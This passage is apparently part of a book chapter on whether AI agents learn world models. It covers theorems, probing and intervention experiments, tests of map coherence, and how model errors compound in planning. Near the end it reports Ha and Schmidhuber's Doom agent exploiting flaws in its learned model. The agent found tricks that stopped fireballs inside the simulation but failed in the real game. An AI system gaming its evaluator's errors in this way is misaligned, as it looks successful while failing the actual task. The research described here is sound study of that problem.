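Even a perfect transition model leaves out some of the causal knowledge an agent needs to adapt to changes in its environment. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues compare this with their own theorem about new goals in an unchanged environment, and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

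Suppose a lamp at the ferry dock is lit on exactly the days when the ferry runs. A transition model can give the probability that the lamp will be lit and the ferry will run tomorrow. That probability is the same whether the crew light the lamp because they are sailing or sail because they see the lamp. An agent can use the model to plan for any goal as long as nothing changes. But if someone breaks the lamp, the agent can't work out whether the ferry will still run unless it knows which causes which.

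A transition model also doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a bus and a tram are each late one day in ten. If the agent takes the tram and it is late, the model doesn't determine whether the bus would have been late that day too. They might always be late together, because of traffic, or never be late on the same day. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the bets about transitions can't in general settle such questions, so we need other evidence to judge whether an agent's model is accurate about them.

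### From a policy to a representation

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a model. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, for instance to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their result concerns the information level of representation, which requires only that someone could read the model off the policy.

An agent can act optimally on every goal in the proof without being able to plan. Suppose an engineer who knows the six-junction town gives a robot a table of first moves for the bets in the proof, and programs it to wander at random after that. With 50 tries, each of the 120 probabilities needs 50 entries, one for each useful value of k, so the table has 6,000 entries. Cifuentes showed that wandering is good enough for these goals, so the robot will do as well as possible on all of them. An investigator could recover the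 town's transition model from the robot's choices and use it to plan routes, even though the robot couldn't plan one itself.

The entries for the drawbridge change from "more than" to "at most" at the right place, so the table carries information about the probability. But the robot looks up one entry at a time and never compares entries, just as the vervet monkey never compares its alarm calls. On Shea's account, the table's structure matches the world, but the robot doesn't exploit that structure.

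The robot is good only at the goals used in the proof, and a defender of the theorem could object that a general agent must handle far more. The town has 24 combinations of a junction and a direction, and a single step of a goal can specify any set of these, which gives about 17 million possibilities. A goal of depth 2 can let the agent choose among any selection of two-step sequences. No physical memory could list all these goals, so a general agent must work out its choices from something smaller, and a transition model is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to have models that they use, but it relies on a limit on memory, which is not among the theorem's assumptions.

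The model that the algorithm recovers is also distinct from any model that guides the agent. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model, which it uses to generate its actions. Suppose an agent's own model gives the drawbridge a probability of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3. The agent will then switch at about 50 instead of 30. It will lose nearly all its bets for values of k around 40, so its failure rate will be close to 1 and the theorem will no longer apply. The theorem guarantees that the recovered model is accurate only because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

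We need a different assumption to find out what this agent misrepresents. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm will recover the agent's subjective model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model, whether or not they succeed in the world. From the switch at 50, we can then infer that the agent's model gives a probability of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.2. But this assumes that the agent has a model and follows it. An older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage has the same limitation. It lets us assign beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent enough, but Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to do this even for an agent that acts at random.

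An investigator who has only an agent's choices must make an assumption before she can learn anything from them. If she assumes the agent succeeds, she can learn about its environment. If she assumes it has a model, she can learn what the model predicts, including its mistakes. The choices alone don't prove both that the agent has a model and that the model contains a particular error.

The theorem still counts against Brooks, who held that robots could look at the world instead of modelling it. A robot can't win the drawbridge bet by looking, because it has to commit before its first try. Unless the probabilities have shaped its policy in some way, nothing would make it switch at the right k. Richens and colleagues infer that any training method that produces a general agent must also teach it how its environment works. But Brooks opposed a central model that a robot builds and consults,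 and the theorem allows the same knowledge to be spread through a policy with no such model.

An agent can also have a model without doing well on these bets. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know its environment well and still plan badly, in which case their algorithm might miss much of what the agent knows. Examining the agent's internal activity might then reveal some of that knowledge. It would also help to distinguish the robot with the table from one that calculates each bet from a stored probability of 0.3. The two make identical choices on the original goals, but if an investigator changed the stored number to 0.6, the second robot would change all its bets on the drawbridge, whereas she would have to rewrite the first robot's table entries one by one.

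## Finding and testing maps inside trained networks

Researchers can read every number in an artificial network, overwrite any of them, and observe how the network's behavior changes. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the only limit is how much computing the methods need. It is still difficult to work out what the numbers represent.

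Researchers use three kinds of test, and a network may pass one and fail another. Suppose a network steers an agent around the six-junction town. A probe, trained to read the agent's junction from the network's activity, tests whether the activity contains that information. An intervention changes the activity so that the probe reads E instead of B. If the agent then steers as it should from E, the network uses the information. A coherence test checks whether the network's answers are consistent, such as whether it gives the same onward directions from E whichever way the agent arrived.

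### Reading a board from a list of moves

Much of the recent work builds on an experiment with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules.

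The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. At each layer, the network's activity is a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. The linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares on an untrained network, so most of the nonlinear probe's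 success depended on what the network had learned.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read this easily. The network had seemed to store the board in a more complicated form because earlier probes classified discs as black or white.

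Some simple algebra shows why the labels matter. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

c = m × p

Even if the network's activity contains both m and p, no weighted sum of the two equals their product in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. So the first probes found real information about the board, but they may have done part of the calculation that turned it into black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that, with the better labels, a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

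### Places, dates and what a probe can add

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through the models, recorded the activity at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They tested the probes on places not used in training and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted the release dates of songs, films and books with an R² of 0.885.

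These scores don't prove that the model contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that its activity might contain only a separate yes-or-no mark for each country. A probe could then estimate a place's latitude as

latitude = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise, and each w is the average latitude of places in that country. The probe learns these averages from the true coordinates during its own training. It would place every town at the middle of its country, and the model itself would contain nothing about which country is further north.

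A probe that places every town at its country's average latitude can score very well. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 10 and 20, and another has towns at 50 and 60. The probe puts the first two at 15 and the other two at 55. Each estimate is wrong by 5 degrees, but R² is still 0.94, higher than the score for Llama-2.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to the correct location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the average error for the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance.

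Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe has to learn to convert into ours. They accept that the model might instead have yes-or-no marks for regions that cross national borders, such as tropical or Scandinavian, and that a probe could use these to locate an unfamiliar country roughly. The evidence is stronger for dates, where leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence is weakest for New York, where leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.433, not much better than guessing.

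They also found individual neurons that track location or date, and say that basic interventions on these neurons support the claim that the model uses this information. They don't claim to have found a complete world model. A map of where cities are contains no prediction about what an action will do, so it isn't a transition model.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Navigating agents provide a closer comparison with ants and rats. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents couldn't see or feel anything. Their only sensor gave their position relative to their starting point and the direction they were facing. Their network had a general-purpose memory, with no part designed to hold a map.

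The agents reached the goal on 95% of trips in houses they had never entered. Their routes were 63% as efficient as the shortest ones, compared with 46% for a program that followed walls, even though that program was told the better way round each obstacle. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to a single step, the agents almost always failed. Performance improved as memory increased, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels about 89 metres on average.

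The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes. The experimenters also decoded detailed maps of the open floor space from the memory.

The sensor supplied the agent's location, so neither result depends on the agent working it out. The floor plans are more interesting, because the agent wasn't given the positions of the walls. However, a decoder trained on many houses could learn what houses usually look like and complete a plan from a few remembered collisions. Showing that the agent remembers a particular wall would require houses where that wall couldn't be guessed from the rest of the layout.

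Wijmans and colleagues also copied the memory of an agent that had completed a trip into a second agent before it set out. The second agent did much better with the copied memory than without it, on both the same trip and the return trip, and it skipped many of the first agent's detours. This intervention shows that the memory contains something that can guide behaviour.

It is less clear that the agents' memory holds a cognitive map. An ant on a scent trail can also cut out loops without knowing how places off the trail are related. Wijmans and colleagues found that the agents forget detours that don't help them reach the goal, as one would expect if they remember a route with the detours removed. The researchers use "map" for any spatial representation that allows intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts. A test for a cognitive map in the stricter sense would give the second agent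 a new start and goal, both visited by the first agent, and check whether it could get from one to the other by a path the first agent had never taken.

### Changing the board from inside

Li and colleagues used interventions to find out whether Othello-GPT relies on its record of the board. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and calculated how to change the network's activity so that the probe would read black there instead. If x is the activity, the change is

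x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of each step. They made the change in one layer and again in every later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. Then they let it predict the next move.

Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as an error every legal move it missed and every illegal move it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 boards that could occur in a game. It would have averaged 2.68 if it had ignored the change. Over 1,000 boards that could never occur in a game, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if it had ignored the change.

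The impossible boards are the most convincing part of the experiment because Othello-GPT couldn't have learned which moves go with a position that no game can reach. It presumably works out legal moves from its record of the individual discs. The mouse experiment is less convincing, since activating place cells may only have triggered a habit of licking. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a later experiment in which a simple linear change, based on which player owns a disc, was enough to alter the network's moves.

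Some interventions have dramatic effects but reveal less. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified this pattern, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. For example, it named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

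The pattern's causal effects alone don't prove that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge instead of bridges or landmarks in general. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish a pattern's causal effects from its sensitivity and specificity. The pattern was sensitive because it responded to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. It was also specific because only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest responses.

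The Othello experiment went further by checking that each change had the specific effect expected for a different board. A well-informed speaker near a bridge wouldn't respond by repeating the word "bridge".

### When a network's state is a mistake

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a representation must carry information the system uses, but add that it must also be able to misrepresent. They use causal abstraction to explain how a network could do so. Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm.

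One example is a task that psychologists give to children. A child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm for this task checks whether the shapes match, then whether the faces match, and then whether those two answers are the same.

This algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if parts of the network's activity correspond to its steps and have the same effects. For example, if an experimenter changes the part that corresponds to "the faces match", the network's final answer should change just as the algorithm's would. Formally,

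τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. Run gives the resulting state, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network, running it and translating its state should give the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

Suppose a network fits this algorithm except on one pair of different faces. That pair puts the network into the state it is normally in when the faces match, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces as matching.

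But a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the state means "the faces match or they are this odd pair", and the network has represented the odd pair correctly. This is the disjunction problem again, with an algorithm in place of a correlation. To say that the network made a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

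Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network will do in new cases. The first reason provides a standard that belongs to the system, much as Shea's task functions do. The second makes error depend partly on what an investigator wants to predict, so it gives less support to the claim that the network itself is wrong. Neither reason establishes what the network's inputs and outputs represent, which the example takes for granted.

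The approach is still useful for diagnosing particular mistakes. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games instead of random ones, its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. An investigator could use a probe to check whether the network represented a disc incorrectly in those positions, then correct that representation and see whether the illegal move disappeared. If it did, the error would help explain the illegal move, just as the false street from B to E explains why an agent walks into a wall.

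However, a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues, reported by Geiger and colleagues, raises a technical difficulty. It shows that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that can do a task implements every algorithm for it, provided the network is large enough and meets some mild conditions. This resembles Newman's objection that six pebbles can mirror any town if we are free to choose the relation between them.

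One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. Another is to test the translation on inputs the investigator didn't use to find it. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a strange translation, but they say this would explain little, because it wouldn't predict what the network does in new situations. The board representation in Othello-GPT does well by both standards. A linear translation is enough to find it, and the nonlinear probe's translation worked on positions that can't arise in any game.

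### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues raise another objection in a footnote to their theorem about general agents. It can be set out as follows:

1. In an intervention test, we conclude that an agent has a world model if it responds to a change in its internal state as it should respond to the same change in the world.
2. An agent that responds suitably to a wide enough range of changes must have a causal model of the world.
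3. So in assuming that the agent will respond suitably, the test assumes that the agent has a world model.

The argument's weak point is the word "assuming", because Li and colleagues didn't assume that Othello-GPT would respond correctly to an altered board. It might have kept predicting the old moves or produced nonsense, and they would have had to conclude that the board state read by the probe played no part in its predictions. If only an agent with a model can pass the test, as the second premise suggests, passing is good evidence of having one.

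The objection has more force when an investigator finds the internal state by searching for changes that produce the behaviour she wants. With enough freedom to search, she is bound to find some, whether or not the network normally works that way. Li and colleagues avoided this by training their probes to read the board, not to change the moves. Some newer methods do search for such changes, and Geiger and colleagues warn that as these methods become more powerful, they are more likely to find something that works only on the examples used in the search. Richens and colleagues argue similarly that, because the investigator chooses what a probe looks for, it may be unclear whether the model she finds is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

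### What a single legal move can't show

Probes and interventions usually examine one state at a time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network's predictions together describe one consistent world.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows that a legal next move is weak evidence that a network tracks the board. In a variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

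A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that two states are different only if some sequence of moves, which may have to be long, is possible from one and impossible from the other. In the six-junction town, B and E allow the same next moves, so a network that confused them could still choose legal next moves at both. But "east, then south" is possible only from B.

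Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. The distinction test uses routes to two different places and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network finds, and precision is the share of the differences it finds that are real. They count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every step a probability above 1%.

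### Taxi directions in Manhattan

They tried the tests on networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took starting points and destinations from records of real taxi trips and used a street map with 4,580 intersections to generate routes between them. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north, east, north", but the map itself was never given to the networks.

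One network was trained on the shortest routes. Another was trained on the shortest routes after each street's length was randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third was trained on random walks through the streets. All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the first found the true shortest route for 97%. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' activity most of the time.

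| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network with a perfect map would score 1 in every column. The networks trained on shortest routes did badly on both new tests. The network trained on random walks distinguished places almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently.

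The compression score is strict, because a single bad continuation out of 30 counts as failure. If 2.3% of continuations were bad and they were spread evenly, a network would score only 0.5 with 30 continuations and about 0.8 with ten. But Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations they tried made little difference. This suggests that the failures are clustered, with the network making quite different predictions after some pairs of routes to the same place.

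### Streets that can't exist

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the city that each network's directions describe. They asked for directions between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their program kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets whenever the directions fitted them. When a direction matched no real street, the program added the false street that let it follow as much of the remaining route as possible.

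Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that head east, and streets that would need bridges to pass over others. About a fifth of the routes in this sample were invalid. To test whether scattered errors could explain the result, the researchers added random mistakes to the same proportion of correct routes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

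This drawing is evidence that the network's directions don't all describe one realistic city. It would be misleading to treat it as a copy of something inside the network, because the program decided where to put each false street, and other choices would have produced other maps. The network may have no map at all, only many partial rules about which way to go.

Sometimes one can tell that a set of directions is wrong without knowing the city, because the directions contradict each other. Suppose a network gives "east" as the complete route from A to B and also as the complete route from A to D. If A has only one street leading east, at least one of the routes must be wrong. People who had explored the maze with wormholes could at least be right about which places were connected, but the network is wrong even about that.

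### What happens after a detour

These faults might not matter to a passenger who only wants directions, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the networks handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's direction with another legal one chosen at random. The network had to continue from there, and a valid route to the destination always remained.

The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips without detours. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, to 8% when the chance was 10%, and to zero when it was 50%.

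At the 1% detour rate, the network probably failed on most of the trips in which it was forced off its route even once. Its training routes have about 38 turns on average. If the test trips were similar, only about 32% of them would have included a detour, yet the failure rate rose by 30 percentage points. An agent with a correct map of the six-junction town would look up a new route from wherever it ended up.

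These failures don't show whether the fault was in the network's state encoding or in its information about the streets. A network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of wrong turns, so after a detour it may encode the wrong location even if its information about the streets is right. The experimenters could test this by applying their location probe after a detour. If the probe still gave the right intersection, the fault would more likely lie in the information about the streets.

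The network trained on random walks did much better, giving valid directions for 97% of trips with detours at half of all turns and 74% with detours at three-quarters. Yet the same network failed the compression test half the time and its directions produced impossible streets, so an incoherent model can still handle detours well. In these results, how well a network distinguished places predicted its success after detours better than how well it recognised the same place reached by two routes.

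Training data had a similar effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the original Othello-GPT networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and almost 1 for distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0 for compression, and when 10% of its moves were replaced at random, it completed only 5% of games legally. Expert games and shortest routes both leave out most of what could happen, so training on them does little to teach a network what follows from bad choices.

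The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the sets as equivalent only 21% of the time. Because the puzzles were written prompts, some failures may come from how the models read the wording rather than how they represent the seating.

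### Planets without a law of gravity

The street tests concern the task a network was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, tested what a network relies on when it learns something new. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained the orbits and could also answer other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would rely on something like Newton's laws when it learned to answer these other questions.

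They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented these quantities should need only a few examples to find the rule.

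The model's predictions of force were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, it recovered Newton's law every time.

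The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the network saw only positions, which contain very little information about that mass. A planet twice as heavy would follow almost the same orbit, although the sun would pull on it twice as strongly. This may explain part of the failure. But the positions do show how far a planet is from the sun, and three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

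The network may still have an accurate model of something. It predicts the planets' future positions very well, and Kepler's model was accurate about where planets go without representing forces. The experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that the network had discovered the laws that produce those positions, and the changing formulas suggest that it relies on different rules of thumb in different cases.

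Vafa and colleagues used a similar method on Othello. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled new ones. A network that generalises by board position should give the same label to games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. They tried five types of network, each with and without earlier training on Othello. The earlier training made four types better at treating identical boards alike. It made almost no difference for the transformer, the type used in Othello-GPT, which scored 0.703 with it and 0.708 without it. The earlier training also made all five types worse at telling different boards apart.

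A likely reason is that the networks tend to group together boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, because it had learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which tested only whether changing a disc in the network's internal record of the board changes the legal moves it predicts. A network could use that record to find legal moves and still rely mainly on those moves when it learns something else. The difference matters in practice because networks that did better on the labelling test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as telling which player had more discs.

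Further training might replace some of these rules of thumb with something more general. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then after much more training suddenly begins to do well on new ones too. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, which suggests that it has found a simpler rule and no longer needs the memorised cases. Designers can also build in part of the answer. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network designed with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover his law of gravity from orbits.

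## How model errors affect agents that plan and navigate

A network can predict well on the task it was trained for and fail on a related one. An agent that plans with a learned model constantly faces this risk, because it has to use the model to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken yet. Small errors can also build up over a long plan, and a search for the best plan can choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

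### Planning with predictions

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system from Meta that controls a robot arm in this way. An encoder, trained on internet video, turns a camera image into lists of numbers, which serve as the state encoding. A second network, the transition model, learned from recordings of robot arms to predict how those numbers change when the arm makes a given movement. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the encoder was trained on over a million hours of video and the transition model on only 62 hours of robot recordings.

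The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The robot then goes through these steps:

1. It encodes the photograph and the current camera image.
2. It generates random sequences of movements and rolls each one out in the transition model.
3. It scores each sequence by how close the predicted result is to the goal.
4. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones and scores those, repeating this several times.
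5. It makes only the first movement of the final plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The score for a sequence of movements a₁ to a_T is

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's position, z encodes the current image, P is the predicted encoding after the movements, and z_goal encodes the photograph. The bars mean that we add up the absolute differences between P and z_goal, and a lower score is better.

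A plan can fail even when the state encoding and transition model are accurate. For example, a robot trying to pick up a cup can fail if its planner gives almost the same score to an empty gripper beside the cup as to a gripper holding it.

### How errors grow

In a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from another prediction. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the probability that all 50 steps of a rollout are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps, it is about 13%.

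In practice, the errors in a rollout are rarely independent. If a rollout puts a robot in the wrong corridor, later predictions will be about the wrong corridor too. The mistake may also lead to a state unlike anything in the training data, where the model is less accurate. But some errors disappear as the rollout continues. If a model has the starting point of a ball rolled into a bowl slightly wrong, it can still correctly predict that the ball will end up at the bottom.

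The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much such errors can matter. It compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in a model. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the model gets the rewards right. Suppose also that its transition probabilities are wrong by at most ε in total variation, which means that it never misjudges the chance of any event at the next step by more than ε. If γ is the discount on later rewards, the model's value for the policy is wrong by at most

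γε / (1 − γ)²

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is also roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error bound grows with the square of this horizon, so an agent that looks twice as far ahead has a bound about four times as large.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the error can't exceed a smaller amount:

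1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

With γ = 0.99, the original bound allows a model that is at most 1% wrong at each step to be wrong about almost the whole value of a policy. The bound is this high because the usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead calculate how much probability the model and the environment still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, where ε is the maximum error per step.

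Their bound is still large, and they give an example that reaches it. Suppose a robot on a safe path gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 1% chance at each step of falling into a pit and never getting out. With γ = 0.99, the path's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50. An agent that uses a faulty model to choose a policy can lose up to twice the error in value, because it may undervalue the best policy and overvalue a worse one.

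### What re-planning corrects

An agent can prevent much of this growth by observing the result of each action and planning again. Suppose a robot's model predicts that each step takes it 10 centimetres forward, but it moves only 9. To reach a charger 10 metres away, it plans 100 steps. If it never checks its position, it stops a metre short. If it checks after those 100 steps, it plans 10 more, which leave it 10 centimetres short. After another check, it takes one more step and stops 1 centimetre short, even though its model still overestimates each step by a centimetre.

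The arm in *V-JEPA 2* seems to have benefited in the same way. In one test, the movement that the model scored best went in the right direction, but only about half as far as needed to reach the goal. By planning again after each movement, the arm still got within 4 centimetres of its goal in all three reaching tasks.

Re-planning corrects the agent's state encoding but not its transition model. Suppose an agent in the six-junction town wants to get from B to E, and its map shows the false street between them. It heads south, meets a wall, observes that it is still at B, and makes the same plan again. It will be stuck until it changes the map. Re-planning also doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as driving down a staircase that the model left out.

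The agent may also need to look far ahead to choose its first step. In V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place tests, the robot avoided this problem by using two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, which let it plan one stage at a time. V-JEPA 2 acknowledges that as rollouts get longer, the model's predictions become less accurate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

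### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

Model errors that average to zero can still mislead an agent that searches for the best plan. Suppose an agent can take a familiar route, which its model correctly values at 6, or one of 100 unfamiliar routes, each really worth 5. The model's values for the unfamiliar routes have independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these values will typically be about 7.5, so the agent takes that route and gets 5 instead of 6. With 10 unfamiliar routes, the highest value would typically be about 6.5, so a wider search makes the agent overestimate its chosen route by more.

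This problem is worse because a model's errors are often largest where it has little data. The 2022 survey describes a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the model's error on its training data and adds a term for the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that collected the data. This term can grow when an agent changes its behaviour to score well in the model.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case of an agent exploiting errors in its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model on recordings of random play in a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model to stay alive for as long as possible. In some early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs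 disappear as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

The agent could find such tricks partly because it had access to the model's internal state as well as its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They made the tricks harder to use by raising the model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random. The table gives the average number of time steps each agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

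| Temperature | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the best score inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than an agent moving at random, which averaged 210 steps. A trick that depends on the model responding in one exact way is likely to fail when the model's responses vary. But too much randomness makes the model a poor guide to the game, and only scores from the real game could show how much was best.

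Other systems limit how far the agent can depart from familiar behaviour. V-JEPA 2's planner searches only among small movements, because large ones were rare in its training data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a similar limit in Dreamer 4, an agent that also learns its policy inside a model. Training penalises the policy for moving away from an earlier copy that imitates recorded play. These limits also stop an agent from finding a better plan if that plan is unusual.

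Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but the model doesn't have to predict that many steps in one rollout. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation, and a learned estimate accounts for future reward after the rollout ends. Hafner and colleagues also add a little noise to the frames the model has already generated, which makes the model less sensitive to small errors in them.

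As another precaution, the part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the future has no access to the agent's current task, so the goal can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. If this part did have access, it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did.

### Robot arms

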